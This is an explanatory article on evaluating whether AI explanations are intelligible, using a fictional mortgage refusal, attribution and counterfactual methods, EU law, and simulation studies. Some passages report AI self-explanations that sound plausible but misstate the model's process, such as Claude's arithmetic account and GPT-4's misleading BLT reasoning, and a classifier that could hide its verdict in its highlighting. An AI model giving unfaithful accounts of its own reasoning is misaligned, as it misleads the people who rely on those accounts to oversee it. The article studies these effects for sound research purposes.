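# Evaluating whether AI explanations are intelligible to human audiences

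## What is an explanation of an AI system, and when is it intelligible?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science concerned with making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. In this field, an explanation is an account of how a system works or why it gave a particular output. It may be a list of factors, a sentence of English, a diagram, or the system itself, if the system is simple enough to read. Loan applicants, doctors, auditors and engineers can all use explanations, but they have different knowledge and different purposes. An explanation's audience is the group it is meant for, and its intelligibility is how well that audience can understand it and use it for their purposes.

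### Lucie's mortgage

A fictional case in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, shows how an explanation can be long, accurate and useless to the person who asked for it. Lucie applies online for a mortgage, giving the bank her financial history and access to her social media accounts. The bank turns her down within minutes, without any human involvement, because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550 on a scale from 1 to 1000. Lucie wants to know where the score came from, and the bank is willing to show her everything it has.

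It begins with a diagram of SmartCredit, a neural network, which is a program that passes a list of numbers through successive layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and sends the result to the next layer, until the last layer produces the output. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, and the diagram shows the weight of every connection. Nothing in the diagram visibly relates to money. With other training data, the same program could have ended up guessing people's favourite films, so Lucie cannot even learn from the diagram why the output concerns her credit.

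The bank next describes how the network was trained. Programmers fed it long lists of data about people and graded each output, and the program then shifted its weights slightly in whatever direction lowered the error. Lucie asks how they decided which outputs were good. The programmers had millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and they graded SmartCredit by how well its outputs matched those scores. This helps because it connects SmartCredit's numbers with creditworthiness, but it applies equally to every applicant, and Lucie asked why she in particular got 550.

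So the bank lets her watch the calculation for her own case. The network takes in about 100,000 whole numbers, including her count of Twitter followers, performs millions of operations on them, and outputs 550. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that figure means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. She then asks whether the result was due to her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows. The bank can find each of these in the input, but it doesn't know how the network weighed them.

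Cappelen and Dever use the case to introduce a theory of what gives such outputs and inner states their meaning. The case also illustrates how different audiences need different explanations. An engineer repairing SmartCredit might find the diagram and the training record useful. Lucie wants to know what to change before she applies again and whether the bank has treated her arbitrarily, and neither document helps her find out. Real lenders have mostly avoided this bank's situation. Vaughan and Wallach report in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that US law requires lenders to explain credit decisions, so the industry has relied mainly on models simple enough to serve as their own explanation.

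### What else the bank could have offered

Researchers have built several kinds of explanation to answer Lucie's last question, so the fictional bank gives up on it too early. One kind, an attribution, scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Vaughan and Wallach describe two common attribution methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near a single case. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

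*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains how the Shapley calculation works for credit. The lender picks a reference applicant who passed, replaces that person's data with the refused applicant's one block at a time, and notes how the score changes. It then averages each block's effect over all possible orders of replacement. Suppose the reference applicant scored 620. Putting in Lucie's income first lowers the score by 30 points, and her payment history then lowers it by another 40. In the opposite order, payment history lowers it by 50 and income by 20. On average, income therefore accounts for 25 points of the 70-point gap and payment history for 45.

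The sum explains only the difference between Lucie and that one reference applicant. It doesn't show whether the lender chose a sensible reference, or which item within a block led to a bad mark. A bad mark for revolving credit, for example, may come from a high balance or a low limit. These gaps matter legally, because a US lender that refuses credit must send a notice stating the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the commentary on the rule gives two example methods for finding these reasons. One compares the applicant with people at or just above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. The same person could well get different reasons from the two methods, each correct for its own comparison.

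A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, used to find out what the model would have done instead. Lucie might learn that with a somewhat higher income she would have got her loan. European law has moved towards this kind of answer. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the customer has a right to an explanation that makes it possible to understand and challenge the decision. Merely communicating an algorithm does not meet that standard, and the series of numbers from Lucie's bank presumably would not either. Stating how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result could be appropriate.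 Vaughan and Wallach add that a counterfactual suits an applicant who wants to know what to do next, but may be less useful to a data scientist looking for a fault in the model.

Concept explanations explain predictions using ideas people already have, instead of raw inputs. In the TCAV method, a user supplies examples of a concept, such as striped things, and TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to that concept. A lender might try the same with a concept like unstable income.

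The remaining two kinds, self-explanations and accounts of internal mechanism, matter most for language models. SmartCredit can output only a number, but a language model can also write reasons for its answer, and this text is a self-explanation. An account of internal mechanism is based on the model's computation rather than its own words. To produce one, researchers study the activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. They look for patterns that represent something and trace how one pattern affects another.

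### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two ways an explanation can be good, which researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses some information. To show the danger of confusing the two qualities, they imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it.

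An AI system's explanation of how it reached an answer can be plausible and false. When the AI company Anthropic asked its language model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a different account, in which one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. This account is incomplete, because Anthropic's tools capture only a fraction of what goes on in the model, but it is hard to reconcile with carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, and learned to do sums separately. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, think that language models in general produce their self-explanations,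 which they call "highly plausible, questionably faithful", by the same process as their answers, without access to any information about that process.

An explanation can also be faithful but unintelligible. The run of numbers ending in 550 that Lucie saw is as faithful as an explanation can be, because it is the computation, but she couldn't understand it. In the interviews for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), real users also found algorithmically correct explanations unintelligible, and they asked for concrete examples linked to the care setting they worked in.

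Whether an explanation is intelligible depends on who receives it. For Vaughan and Wallach, intelligibility means that people should be able to understand and monitor a system as far as their own goals require. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) uses the analogy of a doctor explaining a diagnosis. The doctor tells a patient about a few high-level indicators from the tests, but gives a colleague the technical reasoning from symptoms and test results to the conclusion. The patient would not be able to follow the technical explanation, and the simpler one would give the colleague no reasoning to check.

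### Must an explanation be plausible to be understood?

Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that a useful explanation needs both faithfulness and intelligibility, each above some minimum, and that neither guarantees the other. In their framework, faithfulness requires stability, which means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Intelligibility requires plausibility, which they describe as agreement with human intuition. They reason that plausibility helps people make sense of things.

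The main claim is persuasive. Lucie's bank failed her on intelligibility, and a lender that gave an innocent reason when the real one was the applicant's race would fail on faithfulness, however clear its letter. The prerequisites are less secure. Pinto and Paquette themselves mention a possible exception to the stability prerequisite. An overfitted model, which has fitted noise in its training data, may treat two nearly identical cases quite differently, and faithful explanations of those cases must then differ too. In a related study, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors ranked consistently, but the rankings of other variables varied considerably. This is a good reason to be cautious about naming an unstable variable in a refusal notice, but it does not show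 that the rankings were unfaithful, since two models can reach similar predictions in different ways.

Plausibility has the same problem, as a well-known case shows. In the 1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule accurately described both the data and the model, but it was dangerous because a hospital that followed it might have sent asthmatics home.

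A doctor would find the rule very implausible but could understand it in a moment. The researchers understood it well enough to see that it had to be removed. They also inferred that the more accurate neural networks had surely learned the same pattern, and decided against using those networks on patients because nobody could tell what else they had learned.

The researchers understood the rule before they thought of intensive care. A defender of the prerequisite could disagree, because Vaughan and Wallach say the researchers were perplexed at first. But they were perplexed that a model would treat asthma as protective, and they had to understand the rule to be perplexed by that. Intensive care explained how the rule got into the model, which is a separate question. The prerequisite also conflicts with Pinto and Paquette's own claim that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence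 of a fault in the model. Someone has to understand the explanation to use it as evidence, and under their scheme nobody could.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, say that people first follow the steps a model took and then judge from their own knowledge whether those steps are plausible, which seems the right order. The mistake of testing an explanation by its plausibility is easy to miss in practice. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a faithful explanation of a model that works sensibly will also be plausible, so the test appears to work. It fails on models that work in strange ways, which are the ones people most need to hear about. Even so, plausibility remains on the standard lists of desirable properties of explanations, including the one in the systematic review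 *Unifying VXAI* (2025).

One kind of surprise does defeat understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg examined text classifiers with two parts: a selector that highlights some of the words, and a predictor that sees only those words and gives the verdict. The highlights are faithful by the usual standard, because the predictor saw nothing else. But the selector could decide the verdict itself and encode it in the highlighting, for instance by highlighting commas for one answer and full stops for the other. To test this, they trained a separate classifier on the pattern of highlighting alone, without the words. On film reviews it recovered one system's verdicts about 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictor could therefore have used such a code, though the result does not prove that it did. If it did, a faithful explanation would mislead readers, because they would assume that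 the highlighted words counted because of what they mean. An audience therefore needs to know how to read an explanation, but need not find its content believable. Experiments would have to show how much harder an unwelcome surprise is to take in.

If plausibility is no guide to understanding, then asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them is a poor way to test whether they understand it. The first problem is what to measure instead. The second is where an intelligible explanation could come from. Lucie's bank examined all of SmartCredit's internals and found nothing there that it could tell her. Better tools for reading a model's internals may change that, or what the internals mean may depend partly on things outside the model, such as the old human credit assessments that SmartCredit learned to match.

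## What would show that someone has understood an explanation?

Suppose Lucie's bank replaces its diagrams with a letter. She reads that her score of 550 was 70 points below that of a successful applicant, and that her payment history accounts for 45 of those points and her income for 25 (the Shapley averages calculated earlier). To find out whether she has understood, the bank could ask her if the letter was clear. It could ask her to describe how SmartCredit works, and check her description. It could ask her a question that the letter doesn't answer directly, such as what she would have scored with a clean payment record. Or it could wait to see whether she gets her loan next time.

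Researchers use four tests of understanding, each with a different criterion: reported satisfaction, a correct mental model (a person's working picture of how a system behaves), the ability to do something new, and success in the audience's own task. A reader can pass one test and fail another, so a study's result depends partly on which test its designers chose.

### The feeling of understanding

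The easiest test is to ask people whether they understand the explanation. Participants rate statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave", an example from Stumpf, Teso and Daly in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, argues that the feeling of understanding differs from understanding itself. He takes understanding to be the ability to draw correct conclusions about a thing, including about what would have happened in other circumstances. The feeling often accompanies this ability, and people use the feeling as a signal that they know enough and can stop looking for more. This signal can be useful in everyday life and still often be wrong.

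The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil tested the feeling of understanding in 2002, using a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. They first taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step account of the mechanism, then tried to answer a question that required knowing it, and then read an expert's explanation. According to Ylikoski, participants re-rated their initial knowledge after each of these stages, and across several studies the ratings dropped strongly each time, with many people shocked at how little they had known.

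This effect is now called the illusion of explanatory depth. It is larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence can't fully explain it. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. The cause of the drop in ratings is less certain. People may try to explain a zip, fail, and lower their opinion of what they know about zips. Part of the drop may also be a general loss of confidence, since Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings for unrelated things.

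Keil suggests four reasons why people overestimate their understanding, and all of them could affect someone who reads about an AI system. People mistake what they can see for what they know, as Lucie might while the letter is in front of her. They understand in general terms what something does and assume that they also understand the details. They can't easily test themselves, because they rarely know what a complete explanation would contain. And they seldom have to explain things, so they have few past failures to learn from. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* also notes that asking how something works can be ambiguous. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants operating instructions, not an account of radio waves. A participant who agrees that they "understand how the system works" may mean only that they could use it.

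These experiments were about household devices, not explanations of AI systems. They also show only that people rate themselves too highly on average, so those who give themselves higher ratings may still know more than the rest. Using ratings to compare explanations is risky, because a smooth but shallow explanation could make people feel they understand more when they don't. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will increase as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get. Some providers may even want this to happen. For example, a lender that would rather not defend its refusals has a reason to write letters that satisfy people without informing them.

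Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, would rule out self-reports as a measure of understanding. Stumpf and colleagues keep self-reports to compare what people think they understand with what they do understand. Overconfident people may rely on a system too much and underconfident people too little. The two positions are compatible, since a self-report can reveal overconfidence only when another test has shown how much the person understands.

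### A correct mental model

The bank could examine what Lucie believes about SmartCredit instead of how she feels about the letter. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish shallow mental models from deep ones. A driver's shallow model of a car covers how to operate it, while a mechanic's deep model also covers how it works inside and how to repair it. Both models can be correct, so whether someone understands enough also depends on what they are trying to do.

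Researchers also can't observe a mental model, so they have to infer it from what people say and do. Ylikoski concludes that the real standard for understanding is performance. If Lucie answered every question about SmartCredit correctly, it would be strange to say she didn't understand it just because her mental model was odd. He accepts that a mental model may well give people this ability.

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, argue that false beliefs sometimes improve understanding, in the sense that they help people reach their goals. Their main example is simplification. A description that leaves out irrelevant details is strictly false, but a user who never meets the cases where it fails is not harmed by believing it, and may act better because it is easier to apply. They also allow for implicit understanding. After long experience, a user may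 know when to rely on a system without being able to say how they know. A researcher would see this understanding by watching the user work rather than by asking them to describe the system.

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute. Some think that understanding why planes fly means knowing a correct explanation. Others think it means being able to use a representation of flight, such as by adapting it to a new case. Researchers who evaluate AI explanations have a practical reason to prefer the second view, whatever its merits as philosophy, because they can test whether someone has an ability.

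### Six abilities

Speith and colleagues set four requirements for a conception of understanding in this field. It should have support from the disciplines involved, from computer science to law and psychology. It should also cover the different forms of understanding that people need, allow researchers to test for understanding, and clarify how understanding contributes to further aims, such as fairness. They argue that defining understanding in terms of abilities meets all four, and they sort the relevant abilities into six groups. Their example is April, a job applicant ranked by a hiring system, but the list fits Lucie's letter equally well.

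| Ability | What it involves | How Lucie could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Grasping what a piece of information stands for | She knows that 45 is a number of points on the credit score, not a percentage |
| Assessing | Judging when an output is inadequate or unreasonable | She can judge whether late payments in her early twenties should count so heavily |
| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | She can estimate her score with a clean payment record |
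| Intervening | Working back from a goal to the change that would achieve it | She can work out what to change in order to pass |
| Explaining | Giving causes, or describing the parts and how they interact | She can tell a friend in her own words why the bank refused her |
| Designing | Specifying the parts of a system and how they work together | She could specify a scoring system that meets set standards of accuracy and fairness |

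The abilities lower in the table tend to be more demanding, but the order isn't strict. Someone who doesn't know much about lending might explain a score correctly and still be unable to assess it. Not every explanation should aim for the bottom row, since Lucie doesn't need to be able to design a scoring system. Even SmartCredit's programmers may not have this ability. Speith and colleagues say that training a neural network doesn't count as designing it, because the developer never specifies how the finished network functions.

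Experimenters have tested most of these abilities. In one study of LIME, participants chose between classifiers that were equally accurate but relied on different strategies, which tests the ability to assess. Other participants have predicted a decision tree's output for a new case, or worked out which values to change to get a different result. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that tests designing.

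One objection that Speith and colleagues answer is that a person can understand without having these abilities. Someone might understand a decision perfectly but lack the language to explain it. They reply that they want a useful conception of understanding rather than a complete definition, and that in practice the missing ability often matters in its own right. For example, a hiring manager who has to explain a rejection to April must be able to put the reasons into words as well as understand them.

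The opposite objection is that people can appear to have the abilities without understanding anything. They may parrot an explanation or guess the system's output. Speith and colleagues deny that parroting is explaining or that lucky guessing is predicting, and say that researchers can detect both by asking people to rephrase the explanation or to predict many different cases. This seems right, but how well it works depends on the design of the test. If a system can only grant or refuse a loan, someone who tosses a coin will be right about a single case half the time, but about ten cases in a row only roughly once in a thousand attempts.

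### Testing Lucie on her letter

The philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks have proposed that scientists understand a theory if they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as tiny particles in motion can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, even without calculating by how much, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often. The criterion depends on context, so a theory can be intelligible to scientists at one time and not at another.

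Lucie passes this test. She can see from the letter, without any arithmetic, that a better payment history would help her more than a better income. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which matching the successful applicant's payment record alone would have raised her score by 40 points, to 590, while matching that applicant's income alone would have raised it by 20, to 570.

She would fail a test of exact prediction, however, even though she has read the letter correctly. The letter attributes 45 points to her payment history, so she would naturally add 45 to 550 and predict 595. The correct answer is 590, because the 45 is an average and her payment history lowers her score by only 40 points when combined with her own income.

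Suppose that the pass mark is 595, and that Lucie waits until the late payments drop off her record, applies again with confidence, and is refused with 590. Judged by the six abilities, she could recognise and partly explain her first score, but her prediction was wrong and her intervention failed. She understood the letter, but it gave her too little understanding of SmartCredit. A researcher who looked only at her prediction might wrongly conclude that she had misunderstood the letter. In a Dagstuhl seminar talk summarised by Stumpf and colleagues, Speith urged researchers to distinguish between understanding of the explanation, of the output and of the model, and to say which they are measuring.

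The example also shows where de Regt and Dieks's criterion is too lenient for this purpose. A rough sense of direction is enough for Lucie to decide what to work on first, but not to decide whether to apply again.

### Whose task?

To test an explanation it gave a loan applicant, a bank could check whether she goes on to get a loan instead of asking her questions about the explanation. Speith and colleagues discuss an argument for this kind of approach by the philosopher Maya Krishnan. She argues that people want to understand AI systems for the sake of other things, such as fairness, and that "understanding" is hard to define, so researchers should pursue those other things directly. Speith and colleagues reply that many different aims depend on the same few abilities, and that without a separate account of understanding nobody can say how an explanation is supposed to help.

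Lucie's second refusal suggests another reason to keep the two separate. She failed for a reason unrelated to how well she read the letter, and if the bank had lowered its pass mark, she would have succeeded without reading it. One person's success or failure is therefore poor evidence of understanding. Comparing many applicants, some with the letter and some without, could show whether the letter helps, as studies of AI-assisted decisions try to do for other explanations. But the comparison alone would not show whether the letter helped because applicants understood it.

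The audience's task determines which abilities to test. Zhou and Danks argue that intelligibility is valuable only where it helps people reach their goals. They divide people into three groups by goal and assign each group a different kind of intelligibility.

Affectees are people like Lucie who are affected by a system but neither use nor build it. They can change at most the inputs, so they need to know which changes to the inputs would have changed the output. They don't need to know how the system computes the output. For example, it is enough for them to know that the output equals x² − y², without knowing which of infinitely many possible procedures produced it. Developers can find out how the output depends on the inputs by running test queries, even on a deep neural network.

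Users, such as a loan officer at the bank, need to know what the system is for and when it works. The officer should know that SmartCredit learned to match the scores of human assessors, and which applicants it scores inaccurately. Much of this should be in the design documents, if the developers wrote them and tested the system properly. Engineers need to know about the system's internal processes so that they can repair or adapt it. Zhou and Danks think that the methods available in 2020 almost never made deep networks intelligible in this way. They also point out that only engineers need the details that companies most want to keep secret.

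The typology works well for Lucie's wish to do better next time, but less well for her question about whether the bank treated her arbitrarily. Facts about which inputs made a difference could expose some kinds of bias, for instance if a change of race would have changed the result. But if she learns that following fans of French film lowered her score, she still doesn't know whether the bank had a good reason to count it. Speith and colleagues handle this kind of question better. They say that April needs to be able to assess her rejection, and that the hiring manager may have to give her the reasons that justify the criteria as well as the criteria themselves. An outside auditor must also assess the system's statistics across all applicants and predict that it will keep meeting the chosen standard of fairness. Zhou and Danks leave room for such additions, since they don't claim that their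 three groups are complete.

### Rating explanations and planning experiments

Testing people takes time, and developers would like some guidance before they start. Robert Hoffman and colleagues offer a scorecard in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), based on discussions with developers in an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. The scorecard ranks explanations by how much they help people explain the material to themselves, because there is evidence that people learn complex material better that way.

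Below Level 1, users get no explanation and can only guess. At Level 1 they see which features the system looked at, such as highlighted regions of an image. Level 2 adds cases the system got right. Level 3 adds cases it got wrong, which users can use to rule out mistaken ideas about how it works. Level 4 provides the system's decision rules, and Level 5 gives the reasons for its failures. At Level 6 users can change an input and see what happens to the output. At Level 7 they also give feedback, which improves both the system and their mental model of it.

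Lucie's letter is at Level 1. If the bank had given her a web page where she could vary her income and payment record, which would be at Level 6, she would have found the figure of 590 within a minute. The ranking therefore works well in her case. But it measures the opportunity to understand, and an applicant who never uses the page will learn nothing from it. Hoffman and colleagues also don't account for the needs of different audiences in the ranking. A loan officer who has to know when to distrust the score might learn more from a good set of examples of the system's failures, at Level 3, than from unlimited experiments with one applicant's data.

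The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divide evaluations of explanations into three levels. The most demanding tests real users on their real task, such as refused applicants deciding what to do next. A less demanding level gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the decisions of an invented lender. Most experiments in which people predict a model's outputs belong to this level. The least demanding involves no people and measures a formal property of the explanation, such as how many factors it lists. Such a property is evidence of intelligibility only if earlier work with people has connected the two. Stumpf complained at Dagstuhl that many studies in the field never involve people.

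The Dagstuhl seminar tried to organize the criteria for evaluating explanations. Speith had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating explainable AI, many of which overlapped or had several names. The participants defined the main criteria and noted whether the evidence for each comes from the model or from people, and whether it is objective or subjective. They then matched criteria to purposes. An audit, for example, needs explanations that are faithful and cover many cases, and an auditor who understands them, but the auditor doesn't have to make better decisions with the system's help.

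The participants also drafted experiments for others to reuse. In one, nurses decide which patient should get a free intensive care bed, first alone and then with an AI system's ranking, which is right 80% of the time. One group sees only the ranking, another also sees a counterfactual explanation, and a third sees the ranking with an attribution. To test understanding, researchers can then give the nurses new cases and ask them to predict the system's ranking. The participants made this test optional because they thought understanding was less crucial for this task than good decisions and appropriate reliance.

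In a second draft, on the fairness of a hiring system, the participants list actual understanding as one of the things to measure, separately from whether people find an explanation useful. But in the task they describe, people look at several screen designs and fill in a questionnaire about how well the system does its job, with online volunteers playing applicants if necessary. Opinions about the system can't show whether anyone has understood it. Researchers who reuse this design should add questions with right and wrong answers.

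### The legal standard

European law sets a standard for the explanation itself and does not require a test of whether the reader understood it. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 12 requires organisations to provide this information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". In the Austrian phone contract case, C-203/22, the Court of Justice read these provisions together and held that neither a bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is concise and intelligible enough.

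The customer's right to understand and challenge the decision mainly requires what Speith and colleagues call the ability to assess, because nobody can challenge a decision effectively without some idea of what is wrong with it. The counterfactual information that the Court suggested would also help with predicting and intervening. Lucie's letter doesn't give enough of this information. The bank could improve it by adding one sentence saying that a clean payment record would have brought her to 590, five points below the pass mark.

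Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR right is aimed at fully automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most when a human makes the final decision with the help of a score. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

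Neither law requires a lender to find out whether applicants understand its letters. A lender that wanted to know could send a draft to a few dozen volunteers and ask them what score Lucie would get with a clean record. If most of them answered 595, the lender would have good reason to rewrite the letter.

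## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

A simulation test measures simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs. A lender could run one by asking volunteers what Lucie would score with a clean payment record, and comparing the predictions of those who have read the letter with the predictions of those who haven't. Prediction is the easiest ability to mark, because the model's outputs are the right answers.

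### How the test works

In the forward version of the test, participants predict the model's outputs for new inputs. They first study example inputs with the model's outputs, then make their predictions. Next, they study the same examples with explanations added and make a second round of predictions.

In the counterfactual version of the test, participants see an input, the model's output for it, and an altered input. They predict the model's output for the altered input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Lucie's volunteers would be taking this version, because the clean payment record is a change to her real application.

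The score is the difference between the two accuracies:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If volunteers get 60 of 100 predictions right without the letters and 72 with them, the gain is 12 percentage points. We subtract the score without letters because anyone who knows that late payments count against borrowers can predict many of SmartCredit's decisions before reading anything. A negative gain means the explanations misled people.

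Hase and Bansal (2020, *Evaluating Explainable AI*) ran the first simulation tests designed to isolate the effect of the explanation. In some earlier experiments, people predicted the model's outputs for the same inputs that the explanations covered, and many explanations give the output away. Hase and Bansal explained the model's outputs for some inputs, then tested people on other inputs or on changed versions of the explained ones. They also measured how accurately people predicted without explanations. The model was right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half, so nobody could do well by giving the true answer instead of the model's. People had to make a prediction for every input, because otherwise an explanation that applied only to a few easy cases would look better than it was.

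### Early results

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME estimates how much each feature affects the output for inputs close to a given case. Anchor gives a rule, and the output will probably stay the same for cases that meet it. A prototype explanation shows a similar known case, and a decision boundary explanation shows a series of edits that reverses the output. The fifth kind combined the other four.

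Only two results showed a clear improvement. LIME raised people's accuracy on the income data by about 11 points, from an average baseline of 71%. Prototype explanations raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by almost 10 points, from an average baseline of 63%. Even these results need some caution, because Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons, grouping the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test. At their 5% threshold, about one in twenty comparisons would pass by luck if no explanation had any effect.

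In one case, an explanation was correct but didn't help. The model had rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that single word. The changed review called the film "teary" instead. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so readers knew that the word was enough for a positive rating but not how the model would rate the review without it.

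The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. These ratings did not predict whether the students correctly guessed the system's output for the changed version. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the counterfactual test to explanations that language models give for their own answers. They asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled readers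 about how the model would answer a related question.

To measure how often this happens, Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision, the share of these implied answers that the model gave, averaged about 80% on yes/no questions across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This figure is hard to interpret because they didn't test how well people could predict the answers without explanations. If people could have predicted 75% of them anyway, the explanations added little.

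Their other main result is that the explanations people found more plausible were no more precise, with correlations of 0.012 and 0.021 on two standard measures. For each question, they compared four explanations, from two models that each explained themselves either before or after answering. Each explanation of a yes/no question had only about six usable follow-ups, so noise could hide a weak link. But a strong link would probably have shown up, and Hase and Bansal's ratings also suggest there isn't one.

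### A test of GPT-4's explanations with 28 people

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) added the missing condition. Its 28 volunteers were students with good English, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Most used language models often, but only two knew explainable AI in depth.

Each volunteer saw a yes/no question, the answer that a "robot" (GPT-4) had given, and a follow-up question. They rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that they could work out the robot's answer to the follow-up, guessed yes or no, and wrote a sentence or so about how they had decided. The instructions stressed that they should predict the robot's answer rather than give their own. In a second phase, they saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the first question.

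Hong and Roth suspected that results would depend on how the follow-ups differed from the original questions, so they used seven kinds for each of 50 original questions. Three language models each wrote one kind freely. The other four kinds make controlled changes based on the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, which describe how people cooperate in conversation:

- A presupposition flip changes a condition behind the question. After asking whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, it asks whether they could if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of pins.
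- A lexical substitution replaces the key term with a synonym or a broader term.
- A scalar adjustment makes a word of degree stronger or weaker, for example by turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"
- Contextualization adds one or two relevant facts to the question.

Average confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Each row of the table below covers 100 predictions per phase.

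| Kind of follow-up | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Contextualization | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | +2 |

The kind of question affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, people correctly predicted 82% of answers after a scalar adjustment and 36% after a presupposition flip, below the 50% expected from guessing. No explanation changed accuracy on any kind of question by more than 6 percentage points.

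The volunteers' written reasons suggest why. Hong and Roth describe four patterns in them, using selected cases, but don't count how often each one occurred.

Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up question. One volunteer read that certain programmes provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and inferred that, according to the model, few American students were guaranteed lunch. In other cases, the follow-up was so similar to the original question that people had already guessed correctly that the answer would stay the same, so the explanation only confirmed their guess.

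A third group of explanations didn't cover the changed condition in the follow-up. GPT-4's explanation for the bowling question mentioned the Oscars' shape and weight, and also that they are awards not meant for games. The follow-up corrected the shape and weight, but the other reason still applied, so a reader can't tell which reason would decide the new answer.

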